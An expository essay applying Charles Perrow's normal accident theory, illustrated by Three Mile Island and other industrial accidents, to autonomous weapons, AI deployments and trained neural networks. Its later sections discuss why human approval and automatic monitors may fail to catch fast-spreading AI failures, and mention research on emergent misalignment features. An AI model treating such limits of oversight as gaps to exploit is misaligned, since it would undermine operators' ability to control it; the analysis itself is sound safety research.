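# Whether advanced AI is a normal accident technology

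## Perrow's theory of normal accidents

Normal accident theory, which comes from the sociology of organizations, seeks to explain why some technologies have serious accidents that no one on duty can understand in time. The American sociologist Charles Perrow set it out in *Normal Accidents* (1984, updated 1999), a study of nuclear plants, chemical plants, aircraft, ships, dams and spacecraft. His argument, which grew out of a single case, was that in some systems the parts can affect one another in ways nobody planned, and trouble spreads faster than people can step in. Training and safety equipment make serious accidents rarer in such systems but never rule them out. Whether advanced AI is one of these systems depends on exactly what Perrow claimed.

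In 1979 Perrow wrote a paper for the President's Commission on the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. He usually explained organizations by who holds power in them, but he recalled in *Getting to Catastrophe* (Perrow, 2012) that he quickly decided something else was at work here.

### Three Mile Island

The reactor moved heat through two loops of water. The primary loop, which was radioactive and under high pressure, ran through the core and heated the secondary loop, where water boiled into steam that drove a turbine. At about four in the morning on March 28, 1979, two pumps in the secondary loop stopped. The cause was probably a cup or so of water that had leaked through a seal in the equipment that cleans the secondary water and set off a false control signal. Three more failures followed, and according to Ohio University's *Book Review*, a chapter-by-chapter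 account of Perrow's book, all four happened within the first thirteen seconds.

Emergency pumps started automatically to replace the lost flow, but they were pumping against valves that someone had closed during maintenance two days earlier and nobody had reopened. An operator confirmed that the pumps were running. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Nuclear Plant Accidents* describes how tags on the control panel's switches hid the lights that would have shown the valves were closed. About eight minutes passed before anyone noticed the closed valves. The tags were themselves a precaution, and Reason's *Who Caused Three Mile Island?* reports that the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) required them on indicators that were out of service.

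The primary loop could no longer shed heat, so its pressure rose. The reactor shut itself down, which stopped the chain reaction but not the heat, since fission products keep releasing it for days. A relief valve opened, as designed, to lower the pressure. When the pressure fell, the control system signaled the valve to close, but it stuck open. The panel light showed only that the signal had been sent, so the operators believed the valve was closed while some 32,000 gallons of radioactive coolant drained through it over 140 minutes.

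The operators then made things much worse. High-pressure injection pumps had come on to flood the core with cold water, and the operators cut them back to about half because they were worried about the pressurizer filling. This tank normally holds water in its lower half and a cushion of steam above, which absorbs shocks in the pipes. If it fills with water, which engineers call "going solid", an ordinary shock from a closing valve can break a pipe, and the crew had been trained to prevent that. They now had two contradictory readings. Pressure in the core was low, which suggested a leak, but the pressurizer was filling, which suggested too much water. The readings were misleading because water in the core was turning to steam, and no instrument measured the core's water level directly.

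Perrow's 1981 article, *Normal Accident at Three Mile Island*, describes innocent explanations for other clues. The relief valve had been leaking for weeks, so odd readings from its drain pipe meant little. The crew blamed a sudden pressure spike on a faulty instrument, and some instruments were in fact malfunctioning that morning. So many alarms were sounding that the operators had to turn some off, and the computer's printout of events fell an hour and a half behind. About two hours in, a newcomer to the control room saw what the others had missed. By then the damage was severe, and more than half the core melted. Thirty-three hours into the accident, hydrogen from the overheated fuel cladding exploded inside the containment building, producing about half the pressure the building was designed to withstand.

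The President's Commission put most of the blame on the operators. Perrow defends them by pointing to an earlier accident. On September 24, 1977, a relief valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, and the operators there also cut back the injection pumps. Davis-Besse was running at about nine percent of capacity, and its crew found the valve before the core was damaged. Mike Derivan, the shift supervisor that day, later defended the Three Mile Island crew in *TMI Operators Took Actions They Were Trained to Take*. Even Babcock & Wilcox, which built the Three Mile Island reactor, could not settle on the right response. One of its engineers warned against cutting back the pumps, but others feared that leaving them on would fill the pressurizer completely with water. The warning stayed inside the company until after Three Mile Island, when it went out to every plant with the same equipment.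 Operators at one of those plants followed the new instructions with dangerous results, and the instructions were soon changed back toward the old ones.

This history also counts partly against Perrow. An engineer at the Tennessee Valley Authority had described almost exactly this sequence in a report that reached the NRC in November 1977 and Babcock & Wilcox the following April, which makes it hard to call the accident unforeseeable. Perrow replies that warnings stand out only afterwards. Utilities were sending the NRC some 2,000 event reports a year, and he argues that no memo could have helped the operators unless they already knew which type of accident they were in. This is a good defense of the operators but a weaker one of the manufacturer, whose engineers knew of a specific mistake and had about eighteen months to act on it.

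### System accidents and component failures

Perrow divides a plant into four levels. A part is the smallest piece, such as a valve. Parts that do one job together make up a unit, such as a steam generator. Several units make up a subsystem, such as the secondary cooling loop, and a dozen or two subsystems make up the system, which is the whole plant. Trouble that stays within a part or a unit is an incident, even if it forces a shutdown. Trouble that disrupts a subsystem or the whole system is an accident. Safety devices often sit at the boundary between units and subsystems, so whether they work often determines whether an event is an incident or an accident.

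Perrow distinguishes two kinds of accident by whether anyone had anticipated how the failures would connect. In a component failure accident, one or more parts, units or subsystems fail and the consequences follow an expected sequence, as when a dam gives way because part of it was weak. A system accident, Perrow's technical name for a normal accident, involves the "unanticipated interaction of multiple failures". The people running the system generally cannot understand this interaction for some critical period. Both kinds begin with the failure of a part, and either can be large or small.

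Perrow uses "normal" to mean inherent in the system, not frequent: "It is normal for us to die, but we only do it once." He estimated that a tenth of the roughly 3,000 event reports American nuclear plants filed each year described accidents, and that 5 or 10 percent of those were system accidents. That is fifteen to thirty system accidents a year, almost all of them harmless to the public.

Perrow later applied the label strictly. In his encyclopedia entry *Accidents, Normal* he excludes the Challenger explosion, the Bhopal gas leak, Chernobyl and the Exxon Valdez oil spill, all of which he attributes to large and avoidable mistakes. In 2012 he also excluded Fukushima, and defined a normal accident as one in which everyone "tries very hard to play safe" but failures still interact and cascade. Three Mile Island, his founding case, fits that definition poorly, because he says in the encyclopedia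 entry that people at all levels of the company did not appear to have tried very hard. It better fits his 1984 definition, which depends on how the failures interacted.

A system accident need not be a catastrophe. Perrow measures catastrophic potential separately, by how many people a system could harm, and he gives most weight to bystanders and future generations, who never agreed to the risk. Catastrophes also take bad luck. After Bhopal, the US government counted seventeen releases at American plants over twenty years that could have done the same harm, but each time some other condition was missing, such as an unfavorable wind or a crowd nearby.

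### Interactive complexity

Perrow defines complex interactions as unfamiliar, unplanned or unexpected sequences that operators either cannot see or cannot immediately understand. He calls all other interactions linear, including some unplanned ones. For example, a crane's cable snapping above a boiler is unplanned, but the crane operator can see what is about to happen.

The grounding of the tanker *Dauntless Colocotronis* on the Mississippi shows the difference. The ship grazed a submerged wreck that some charts showed in the wrong place, and the gash happened to open where a cargo tank adjoined the pump room. Oil seeped into the pump room, warmed, thinned, and ran through a seal around a shaft into the engine room, where it evaporated and exploded. The crew sprayed water on the fire, which spread the oil. Later a trained fire team opened a door, heard explosions, and withdrew from that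 part of the ship because they thought oil vapor was exploding. The explosions had come from three supposedly empty gas tanks stored behind the door. The cargo tank had no functional connection to the engine room and affected it only because the two were close together.

Perrow lists features that make such interactions likely. His examples come from industrial plants and ships, but each feature has a household equivalent.

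| Indicator | What it means | Household example |
|---|---|---|
| Common-mode connections | Several functions depend on one part, so they fail together | One circuit breaker feeds both the basement pump and the flood alarm |
| Proximity | Unrelated parts sit close enough to affect each other | A bath overflows upstairs and shorts the kitchen lights |
| Feedback loops | An action comes back to its source by a route nobody intended | Two sleepers have swapped the controls of a double electric blanket, and each keeps correcting the other's side |
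| Indirect information | Operators infer the state of a process because they cannot observe it | An oven light shows that someone has turned the dial, whatever the heating element is doing |
| Limited understanding | People know that a process works but not why | A baker's usual recipe fails with a new brand of flour, and he cannot say what changed |
| Limited substitution | Specialized people and materials cannot stand in for each other | Only one person in the office understands the payroll software |

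Perrow also counts closely connected subsystems, and controls that affect one another, as features of complex systems. Complexity is a matter of degree. Most interactions are linear even in a nuclear plant, and the systems most prone to system accidents are perhaps 90 percent linear, compared with 99 percent for safer ones. Complexity is also not the same as size or sophistication. Building F-16 fighters is difficult but linear, while Perrow classes universities as complex even though they involve little machinery.

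### Tight coupling

A system is tightly coupled when little in it can absorb a disturbance. Perrow's signs of tight coupling are that the process cannot wait, its steps come in a fixed order, and only one method reaches the goal. Such a system also tends to have little slack in supplies, equipment or people, and its only buffers and substitutes are those its designers built in.

A soufflé and a stew differ on all five. A soufflé has to go from oven to table at once, while a stew can sit for an hour. The cook must fold in the beaten egg whites just before baking, but can add carrots to a stew at almost any point. A soufflé needs an oven, while a stew will cook on a stove, in a slow cooker or over a fire. A cook with exactly enough eggs has no slack, so one bad egg ruins the dish. If the soufflé collapses, the cook needs a backup prepared in advance, such as a cake in the freezer, but a can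 of tomatoes that happens to be in the cupboard can save a salty stew.

Tight coupling is partly a design choice. At Three Mile Island, the steam generators could boil dry within two or three minutes of losing their water, compared with fifteen or thirty minutes in other manufacturers' reactors. The plant's Babcock & Wilcox design had a commercial advantage because the reactor could keep running when the turbine stopped, but it left operators less time to think. Some improvisation was still possible. The crew cooled the core with two pumps that were not designed for that purpose. One soon failed, and the other ran for days, until the coolant could circulate without it.

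### The chart

Perrow's 1981 article treated "highly interactive" and "tightly coupled" as nearly the same thing. The book separates them and plots technologies and organizations on a chart, with interactions running from linear to complex on one axis and coupling from loose to tight on the other.

| | Linear interactions | Complex interactions |
|---|---|---|
| **Tight coupling** | Rail transport, dams, power grids, marine transport | Nuclear plants, chemical plants, aircraft, space missions |
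| **Loose coupling** | Most manufacturing, trade schools, the post office | Universities, research and development firms, mining |

Nuclear plants are at the extreme of the complex and tightly coupled cell. A railway leaves almost as little room for delay, but when something breaks, staff can usually see what it was and what it will affect. In a university, almost anything can affect anything else, but this hardly matters because another teacher can cover an absent colleague's class and a dean can reverse a bad decision next term. Most manufacturing is neither complex nor tightly coupled. Only systems that are both are prone to system accidents, which require unexpected interactions and too little time to contain them.

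The axes of Perrow's chart have no units, and a system's position on the chart can change. Air traffic control became less tightly coupled as separation rules and narrow routes kept aircraft apart. A system can also become more tightly coupled within hours. In 1967 the captain of the tanker *Torrey Canyon* took a shortcut through the Scilly Islands to save about six hours, because missing the tide at his destination would have delayed him by five days. Fishing boats delayed a turn, the helm was still on automatic when he needed it, and the ship ran aground and spilled 100,000 tons of oil. Perrow argues that commercial pressure had pushed the ship toward the corner of the chart where he places nuclear plants.

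### Why better management does not remove the problem

Perrow argues that good management is not enough to prevent accidents in systems that are both complex and tightly coupled, because the two properties call for opposite kinds of organization. When failures interact unexpectedly, the people closest to the equipment are best placed to work out what is happening, and they need the freedom to investigate and depart from the manual. When a process is fast and its sequence fixed, there is no time to investigate, so someone with a view of the whole system has to decide the correct response beforehand. Operators then have to carry it out at once, because improvising in one place upsets the rest. A dam can run on strict central control and a university on local discretion, but a nuclear plant needs both from the same people at the same moment. Perrow writes that "we could not find a way to have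 both."

The crew at Three Mile Island was under central control through its training, which told operators to keep the pressurizer from filling completely with water ("going solid"), but that rule was wrong for the accident they faced. Perrow's case is strongest for nuclear plants. He says he doesn't know enough about chemical plants to say whether the conflict between central and local control is a constant burden there, though he would expect it to be. The encyclopedia entry also makes a weaker claim than the book, calling it "difficult, and perhaps impossible" to be centralized and decentralized at once. Researchers who study high reliability organizations, which run hazardous technologies with few serious accidents, doubt that such accidents are inevitable. Perrow also worries that managers may prefer to run dangerous technologies through highly centralized, authoritarian organizations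 as a remedy.

Operators cannot train for every combination of failures. Three Mile Island had one or two thousand valves, and operators expected to find one or two out of position at any time. A thousand valves make 499,500 possible pairs. Almost none of those pairs matter, but nobody can rehearse them all to find the few that do, and system accidents often involve more than two failures. The industry therefore trained operators on accidents that designers had anticipated, usually with one main cause. Perrow thinks this training made real system accidents harder to handle, because operators looked for a familiar explanation and kept finding one.

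Safety devices can themselves cause accidents, because every backup is one more thing that can break, start when it should not, or mislead someone. Perrow draws on E. W. Hagen, an editor of the journal *Nuclear Safety*, who concluded that common-mode failures come from "adding complexity to system designs", often complexity that engineers had added to prevent such failures. The light that misled the crew at Three Mile Island was a safety improvement, installed after the same valve failed once before. At the Fermi reactor in Michigan, a sheet of zirconium added at the insistence of a safety committee came loose and blocked the coolant, and part of the fuel melted, though Perrow counts this as a component failure accident. A short circuit in a safety device drained the power of one of the Ranger probes before it could do its work at the moon.

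Backups also protect only against failures their designers anticipated. *Normal Accidents*, a 1985 review in the *Columbia Journal of Environmental Law*, gives an example from Bhopal. The plant had a scrubber to neutralize escaping gas, but the pressure exceeded its design limits. A water curtain rose a hundred feet, but the gas floated about thirty feet above it.

These cases show that safety devices can cause accidents, but not that they cause more accidents than they prevent. The evidence is biased because a backup that works leaves no accident to write about. Perrow makes the same criticism of accident investigators, who blame conditions A and B without checking the plants that had both and no accident, and it also applies to his own examples. But his argument requires only that no amount of added equipment can reduce the risk of a system accident to zero, and the cases do support that.

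Perrow went on to recommend that society abandon some technologies, nuclear power among them. The argument underneath that recommendation needs one repair. He sometimes writes as if complexity and coupling produced accidents by themselves, and *Perrow's 'System Accidents'*, a short note on aviation safety, objects that a standing condition cannot cause an event: something has to happen first. With the trigger put in as its own premise, the argument runs:

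1. Nothing that people design, build and run is perfect. Designs, equipment, procedures, operators, supplies and the surrounding environment all fail from time to time.
2. In an interactively complex system, some of these failures will eventually interact in a way that designers did not foresee and that operators cannot understand while it is happening.
3. In a tightly coupled system, the resulting trouble spreads before anyone can work out what it is and stop it.
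4. Training, better organization and safety devices make such accidents rarer but cannot eliminate them. Nobody can rehearse every combination of failures, added devices bring new interactions, and no organization can fully combine the local freedom that complexity requires with the central control that tight coupling requires.
5. Therefore, a system that is both interactively complex and tightly coupled will have a system accident if people run it for long enough, and if it also has catastrophic potential, that accident may be a catastrophe.

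## The case that AI systems are prone to normal accidents

Perrow's conclusion applies to any system that is both interactively complex and tightly coupled, so it applies to AI if AI systems have both properties. Two papers from 2016 argued that autonomous weapons, which choose and attack targets without a person approving each one, would probably have both. Later authors extended the argument to ordinary software and the infrastructure that relies on it. They use the same theory, but do not all make the same claim.

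### Autonomous weapons

Paul Scharre's *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk* (2016), a report for the Center for a New American Security, compares autonomous weapons with semi-autonomous ones, which wait for a person to authorize each attack. Scharre assumes that both kinds work properly under most conditions and asks what happens when they don't. He measures the danger by damage potential, the harm a weapon can do between when it starts to fail and when someone can correct it. This depends on how destructive the weapon is, how fast it attacks, how much ammunition it carries and how far it can travel. A single-use missile that homes in on the wrong radar does its damage once, but a drone that hunts radars on its own could keep attacking the wrong targets until it ran out of ammunition. Damage potential therefore combines how little time people have to step in with how much harm the system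 could do, which Perrow treats separately.

Scharre doubts that testing can find every fault. Studies have found an average of 15 to 50 errors per thousand lines of code in the software industry, and rigorous testing has in some cases cut that to between 0.1 and 0.5. The F-35 fighter has more than 20 million lines, so even at those lower rates it would contain 2,000 to 10,000 errors. NASA got the space shuttle's code down to zero errors, but that took teams of engineers for about 500,000 lines. A system accident also requires faults to interact, and Scharre agrees with Perrow that nobody can check all the combinations.

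He adds that identical weapons run identical code, so a flaw in one is probably a flaw in all of them, and large numbers could fail together and attack their own side's forces. Eight F-22 fighters had a milder failure of this kind on the aircraft's first deployment to the Pacific. When they crossed the international date line, all their onboard computers shut down, and the Air Force nearly lost the planes. Testing had not shown what the software would do there. In Perrow's terms, this looks like a common-mode failure and probably not a system accident, since a single flaw seems to explain it.

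The United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR) published the other paper, *Safety, Unintentional Risk and Accidents in the Weaponization of Increasingly Autonomous Technologies* (2016), which later work credits to UNIDIR researcher John Borrie. It draws on the political scientist Scott Sagan, who applied Perrow's theory to American nuclear forces and stressed that safety is only one of an organization's goals. For example, a commander might want a weapon to keep radio silence to surprise the enemy, even though its operator then couldn't tell if it began to misbehave. The commander might also not want the weapon to be too predictable, because that would make it easier for the enemy to counter.

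UNIDIR also argues that machine learning makes hidden interactions more likely, because even the people who run a trained neural network do not fully understand what it has learned. It calls machine learning systems tightly coupled because many applications rely on a single, largely opaque network. But opacity is a sign of complexity rather than tight coupling, since an opaque system can still leave people time to step in.

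The two papers disagree most about how much a human operator helps. Scharre wants militaries to keep a person in the loop wherever possible, because an operator may not prevent the first mistaken attack but can stop the next one. This assumes that the operator has enough information to judge each attack and does not approve them as a formality. Scharre concedes that control is sometimes only apparent, as when an inattentive driver could in principle grab the wheel of a self-driving car at highway speed. UNIDIR considers human-machine teams insufficient on their own. It notes that accidents with aircraft autopilots have tended to come from the interaction between pilot and machine, and it warns that operators may become scapegoats for weapons they could not have understood. It therefore puts more weight on what governments allow, and its options include a ban or moratorium, though it thinks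 either is unlikely.

### Maas's four reasons

*Regulating for 'normal AI accidents'* (Maas, 2018) extended the argument from weapons to AI in general. Matthijs Maas, then a legal scholar at the University of Copenhagen, thought it plausible that many AI applications are even more susceptible to normal accidents than nuclear power or aviation, and he gave four reasons.

AI systems are complex and opaque. Their software contains bugs, nobody can formally prove how a neural network will behave, and no simulation covers every situation it will meet. When something goes wrong, the cause could be a broken sensor, biased training data, a hostile input or a virus, and the operators may not be able to tell which. Maas describes this uncertainty as a common-mode failure, though Perrow used that term for parts that fail together. Maas's better point is that people learn from near misses, but for some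 AI applications nobody knows what a near miss would look like, so an accident-free record may be a poor guide to how bad the eventual failure will be.

AI systems are also fast and often tightly coupled, especially when they run inside large networks or compete with one another in financial markets, cyberspace or battle. A person watching may notice an error too late to stop it. Automatic monitors and shutdown triggers bring the problem that Perrow found with safety devices, and they can also make people trust the system too much. In the 2003 Gulf War, Patriot air defense units shot down friendly aircraft that a faulty identification system had failed to recognize. Maas cites the case as an example of how operators can end up authorizing mistaken requests out of habit.

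The other two reasons are that the people who build and run AI have goals besides safety, and that they compete with one another. A developer with a release deadline has a reason not to report a small anomaly, and a company may keep an incident quiet because the details could reveal how its system works. Competition makes every other problem worse. Rivals speed up their systems, feed them unreliable data, try to hack or deceive each other's systems, and deploy before they have finished testing. At the extreme, Maas warns of a "flash war", Scharre's term for opposing military systems escalating a conflict by reacting to each other, much as trading algorithms have caused sudden market crashes.

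Perrow's theory has only two conditions, complexity and tight coupling. Conflicting goals and competition may well make accidents more common, but Perrow came to reserve "normal accident" for cases where everyone tries hard to be safe. If a company skips tests to beat a rival and its system then fails, the accident was avoidable and so not normal in this sense. Competition matters to the theory when it removes slack, as the tide and the delivery schedule did for the captain of the *Torrey Canyon*. A trading firm also removes slack when it drops a human check to gain speed.

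Maas allows two exceptions, neither of which holds in war. AI is less prone to normal accidents where people are slow to act on its output. An algorithm that informs prison sentences may be badly biased, but courts take time to use its results, which gives someone a chance to spot the errors. AI may also be safer where everyone involved wants it to be safe, as in health care or transport, because even rivals then have a reason to share lessons.

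The exception for slow decisions is large, because it means the same algorithm can be prone to normal accidents in one setting and not in another. That is hard to reconcile with Maas's statement that regulators should treat such accidents as inevitable. The exception for shared interests is weaker. Nuclear utilities also shared an interest in safety, but the warning that followed the Davis-Besse accident still did not reach the operators at Three Mile Island in time.

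Maas calls his remedies largely speculative, but he thinks AI is easier to reconfigure than a nuclear plant. He would reduce either the coupling or the opacity of a system wherever possible, and limit its speed or autonomy outside the environment it was built for. He would also encourage companies to share incident reports and to use different AI architectures, so that one flaw does not affect every system. Like UNIDIR, he warns against relying on a human in the loop, who may be there only to take the blame. He leaves open whether newer AI systems could monitor others.

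### Availability and incompleteness

Machine learning researchers took up the theory a few years later. Alan Chan wrote *Loss of Control: "Normal Accidents" and AI Systems* (2021) for a workshop on responsible AI at ICLR, a leading machine learning conference. In *Artificial Intelligence Accidents Waiting to Happen?*, Bianchi, Cercas Curry and Hovy (2023) credit Chan with the point that models often perform poorly on data unlike their training data, so using them in the real world can have unwanted consequences.

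Bianchi and colleagues place the AI of their time on Perrow's chart as complex but loosely coupled, in the same cell as universities. They expect future AI to join nuclear plants in the complex and tightly coupled cell. Machine translation is their example of growing complexity. Older translation software worked in separate steps, and developers checked each one, which could stop an error from spreading. A single neural network now does the whole job without those checks. They considered coupling still loose because few systems fed one model's output into another, but they expected it to tighten as developers connected language models to other systems, such as self-driving cars.

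They add two properties to Perrow's. The first is availability. Few organizations can build a nuclear reactor, but almost anyone can download and run a model, so failures can start in many places. The second is incompleteness, meaning that AI systems work only up to some level of performance. Models fail on unfamiliar data, handle some groups of people badly, and can be tricked by attackers. The authors ask whether anyone would accept a nuclear plant that worked correctly 80 percent of the time. Both properties give accidents more chances to begin, but they don't affect whether failures will interact in ways that operators cannot follow.

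Bianchi and colleagues use "coupling" more loosely than Perrow does. They treat parts as tightly coupled when the parts are connected and depend on each other, so they cite children who ordered toys through Amazon's Alexa voice assistant as evidence of tight coupling between speech recognition and a credit card. But a toy order takes time to arrive, and a parent can usually cancel or return it, which Perrow would call slack. The remedy that Bianchi and colleagues propose fits his meaning better. If a language model controlled a car, they suggest, a screen asking the driver to confirm each operation would loosen the coupling.

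Most of the real incidents the essay lists look like component failures. A translation system rendered "Good morning" as "Attack them", and an innocent man got into trouble with the police. An automated system in India denied food rations to an applicant, who later starved. The harm in the second case was terrible, but in both cases a system produced a wrong result and people acted on it, which is an expected sequence. The essay is more useful as a forecast. It described AI as specialized for individual tasks, with no fatal risks expected soon. Since then, developers have built AI agents, which take many steps using tools such as code, web access or payments. These agents would sit closer to the nuclear plants on the essay's chart.

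### Later uses of the theory

Later writers have mostly borrowed the theory without adding much to it. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) repeats Maas's four reasons in a discussion of safety engineering and treats them as factors that developers and regulators could change. Its summary of Perrow attributes unavoidable accidents to complexity and leaves out coupling. Dietterich's *Robust Artificial Intelligence and Robust Human Organizations* (2018) also leaves out coupling, describing Perrow as arguing that catastrophic accidents are unavoidable in any sufficiently complex system with enough feedback loops. That reading implies that universities should have catastrophic accidents, but Perrow explained that they do not because they are loosely coupled.

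Dietterich, a computer scientist, reaches a different conclusion from Perrow's. He argues that in high-risk uses, people and AI must work together as a high reliability organization, which presumes that good organization can avoid catastrophic errors. *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures* (Williams and Yampolskiy, 2021) also combines normal accident theory with high reliability theory, in a framework for assessing the risks of AI applications.

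Some of these authors also count accidents that Perrow said were not normal accidents. UNIDIR lists Chernobyl and the loss of two space shuttles as failures that happened despite careful design and planning, and Bianchi and colleagues write that Chernobyl unfolded much as Perrow had outlined. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020), a survey of research on keeping humanity safe from advanced AI, correctly reports that Perrow excluded Chernobyl and Challenger. Counting these accidents makes the theory seem to predict more disasters than it does.

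*Unsafe at any AUC* (2026) brings the argument closer to engineering by analyzing AI failures through systems safety, an approach that the engineer Nancy Leveson developed. It adopts Perrow's idea that an accident is "normal" because the system could always have produced it, and that designers would probably have removed the possibility if they had foreseen it. But in systems safety, engineers look for hazards, the system states that precede accidents, and either design them out or add controls that return the system to normal. Perrow's objection to safety devices would apply to those added controls.

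### Models, deployments and infrastructure

The claim that AI is prone to normal accidents can be about a trained model, a deployment (the model together with its tools, operators and surrounding software), or infrastructure that relies on AI. Many of the works above switch between these meanings without distinguishing them.

Policy work that does not rely on Perrow's vocabulary also makes the infrastructure claim. *AI Accidents* (Arnold and Toner, 2021), a brief for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, warns that fragile machine learning tools could cripple the systems they are built into, including power plants, hospitals and financial markets. The Future Society's *Serious AI Incident Prevention Preparedness Athens 2025 Report* (2026) describes an "inevitable risk" of serious incidents as powerful AI enters critical infrastructure, which is a weaker claim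 than that such incidents are inevitable. It also finds that people detect incidents too late and that much of the capacity to respond exists only on paper.

| Level | Claim | Where it appears | What would reduce the risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Nobody can foresee all the ways a trained network will fail | UNIDIR, Bianchi and colleagues | Better ways to explain and test networks |
| Deployment | A model, its tools and its operators interact in unforeseen ways, too fast for people to step in | Scharre, Maas | Human checks that work, limits on speed and autonomy |
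| Infrastructure | Essential services depend on AI, so its failures bring them down | Arnold and Toner, The Future Society | Different models in different places, and a way to run without AI |

The claim about models cannot support Perrow's conclusion by itself. An opaque model harms no one if nobody uses its answers, and a wrong answer that people act on is usually a component failure. The claim about deployments fits the theory best, because Perrow studied whole plants, including their crews.

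Reliance on AI in infrastructure raises the stakes of a failure, but it may not by itself make normal accidents more likely. If a hospital's AI scheduling system crashes and the hospital has no other way to schedule operations, the result is serious but easy to foresee. Perrow classed power grids as tightly coupled but linear, so on his theory AI would make a grid prone to normal accidents only if it also introduced unfamiliar interactions.

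### The argument stated for AI

Put in terms of deployments, the argument matches Perrow's premise by premise:

1. Nothing in an AI deployment is perfect. Models give wrong outputs, software has bugs, tools break, people write bad instructions, and attackers supply hostile inputs.
2. Some deployments are interactively complex, so some of these failures will eventually interact in a way that developers did not foresee and that operators cannot understand while it is happening.
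3. Some of the same deployments are tightly coupled. They act quickly, with little slack between steps, so trouble spreads before anyone can work out what it is and stop it.
4. Testing, human approval, automatic monitors and better organization make such accidents rarer but cannot eliminate them, for the same reasons that training and safety devices could not at the plants Perrow studied.
5. Therefore, an AI deployment that is both interactively complex and tightly coupled will have a system accident if people run it for long enough. If it also controls something with catastrophic potential, the accident may be a catastrophe.

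Maas's sentencing algorithm may be complex, but it leaves people time to catch errors, so the conclusion does not apply to it. In deployments that are both complex and tightly coupled, an accident could happen soon, because thousands of organizations can run the same model at once. A combination of failures that one of them would encounter once in a century might occur somewhere within weeks.

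## Whether trained neural networks are interactively complex

The second premise of the argument that AI is a normal accident technology is that some deployments are interactively complex. The quickest way to establish this would be to show that the neural network inside a modern AI system is interactively complex by itself, because every deployment built on such a network would then be interactively complex too, however simple the rest of it was. This works only if a network has parts that can fail and interact, as the pumps and valves at Three Mile Island did.

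### How a trained network computes

A neural network is a calculation built from units called neurons. Each neuron multiplies the numbers it receives by factors called weights, adds up the results, and passes the sum through a simple function that works roughly like a threshold. Neurons are arranged in layers, and each layer's results are the input to the next. A language model turns a text into lists of numbers, runs them through its layers, and produces a probability for every possible next token, which is a word or a piece of one. Software picks a token, adds it to the text, and repeats the calculation.

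Developers set a neural network's weights through training, not by hand. They start with random weights, then repeatedly run the network on training data, measure how wrong its predictions are, and slightly adjust every weight in the direction that reduces the error. Fine-tuning is a shorter round of the same process on a smaller dataset, usually to teach one task. Once training ends, the weights stay fixed, and only the activations, the numbers that neurons produce while processing a particular text, change from one use to the next.

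Anyone with the weights could check every step of a trained network's arithmetic without learning why it gives the answers it does. In *How Complexity Contributes to Learning Opacity in Machine Learning*, Stein and Raidl (2026) distinguish two kinds of opacity. Prediction opacity means not knowing which patterns in the world the trained network encodes, and learning opacity means not understanding how training produced the final weights. They trace learning opacity to three properties of training: small differences in the starting weights can grow into large ones, each adjustment depends on the results of earlier adjustments, and the path depends on the data. They conclude that training is a complex system and that some of the opacity may be irreducible.

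"Complex" has its natural-science meaning there, in which many elements interact without central control and some kind of order emerges, as when a snowflake forms. Perrow's term is narrower and covers only interactions that baffle the people running the system. A network could easily be complex in the first sense but not in Perrow's.

### What the parts would be

The smallest components of a neural network are its weights. Unlike a valve, an individual weight has no function specified by an engineer and no state that everyone would call broken. Its value is right or wrong only in relation to all the other weights.

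Neurons are slightly better candidates. Some respond to one recognizable thing, but many respond to several unrelated things. The usual explanation is superposition, in which a network represents many more concepts than it has neurons. A concept can correspond to a direction, meaning a particular pattern of activity across all the neurons in a layer. A layer of a thousand neurons has at most a thousand directions that are exactly perpendicular to one another, but it can have vastly more that are nearly perpendicular. Using these lets the network represent the extra concepts with some overlap, which does little harm as long as any one text involves only a few of them. Researchers call a concept represented this way a feature.

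Features are the best candidates for parts. To find them, researchers train a second, simpler network called a sparse autoencoder, which rewrites each pattern of activity as a sum of a few entries from a very long list. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, used a list of 2.1 million entries for the middle layer of GPT-4o. People can name what some of the entries do, and can test a name by turning the entry up or down and reading what the model then writes. Circuits, which are groups of features that work together across layers, would correspond to what Perrow calls units.

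The researchers chose the length of the list of features, and a list half as long would have divided the same activity differently, whereas the valves at Three Mile Island were separate parts before anyone investigated the accident. It is also unclear what it would mean for a feature to fail, because no blueprint specifies when it should be active. Researchers can show that an answer was bad and that a feature contributed to it, but not that the feature malfunctioned. Only the whole network has anything like a specification, since its developers want it to give helpful and harmless answers.

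### Size, opacity and interactive complexity

Bianchi and colleagues support their claim that AI is complex by citing the 175 billion weights of GPT-3, an earlier OpenAI model, and the difficulty of understanding how it works. But size and opacity are not what Perrow meant by complexity.

An assembly line can be enormous and still linear. Perrow explains in *Accidents, Normal* that a failure in the middle will not interact unexpectedly with one near the end. A chemical plant, by contrast, may use waste heat from one stage to warm another, so trouble can spread between stages that are otherwise far apart. He also considers the jet engine less complex than the piston engine it replaced.

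A very small system can be complex. Williams and Yampolskiy describe a problem called bursting in adaptive controllers, which keep a machine steady while continually re-estimating unknown numbers in their model of it. If the machine runs smoothly for long enough, the controller receives too little information to estimate those numbers accurately, and its estimates drift. The machine then begins to oscillate, which gives the controller the information it was missing. The estimates recover, and the machine settles again. Bursting would baffle operators who had never seen it, even if the controller had only a handful of adjustable numbers and its designers knew its equations completely.

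It is also common for a system to be opaque without being interactively complex. An image classifier that sorts holiday photos may contain millions of weights that nobody can interpret, but when it mistakes a dog for a cat, the photo just goes in the wrong folder.

Opacity and complexity overlap, because Perrow counts limited understanding as a sign of complexity. He also writes in *Normal Accidents* that many industrial processes work without anyone knowing quite why, and that small failures in them tend to spread in unexpected ways. A trained network fits that description well. But he adds that, strictly speaking, only interactions are linear or complex, not systems. Opacity makes interactions between failures harder to follow but does not create them.

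### Perrow's eight indicators

Perrow drew his indicators from industrial plants, so some fit a network only by analogy.

| Indicator | In a trained network | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Proximity | Unrelated features overlap in the same neurons | Present, by analogy |
| Common-mode connections | Every task runs through the same layers and weights | Present |
| Interconnected subsystems | Nothing separates the handling of code from the handling of medical questions | Present |
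| Limited substitution | Nobody can swap out one bad feature, but an operator can swap the whole network for an older version | Present inside, absent for the whole |
| Feedback loops | None while computing one token, but each token becomes input for the next | Weak |
| Multiple, interacting controls | Training, fine-tuning and written instructions all steer the same behavior | Present |
| Indirect information | Every number is readable, but its meaning is a matter of inference | Present |
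| Limited understanding | Developers know that training works better than they know why | Present |

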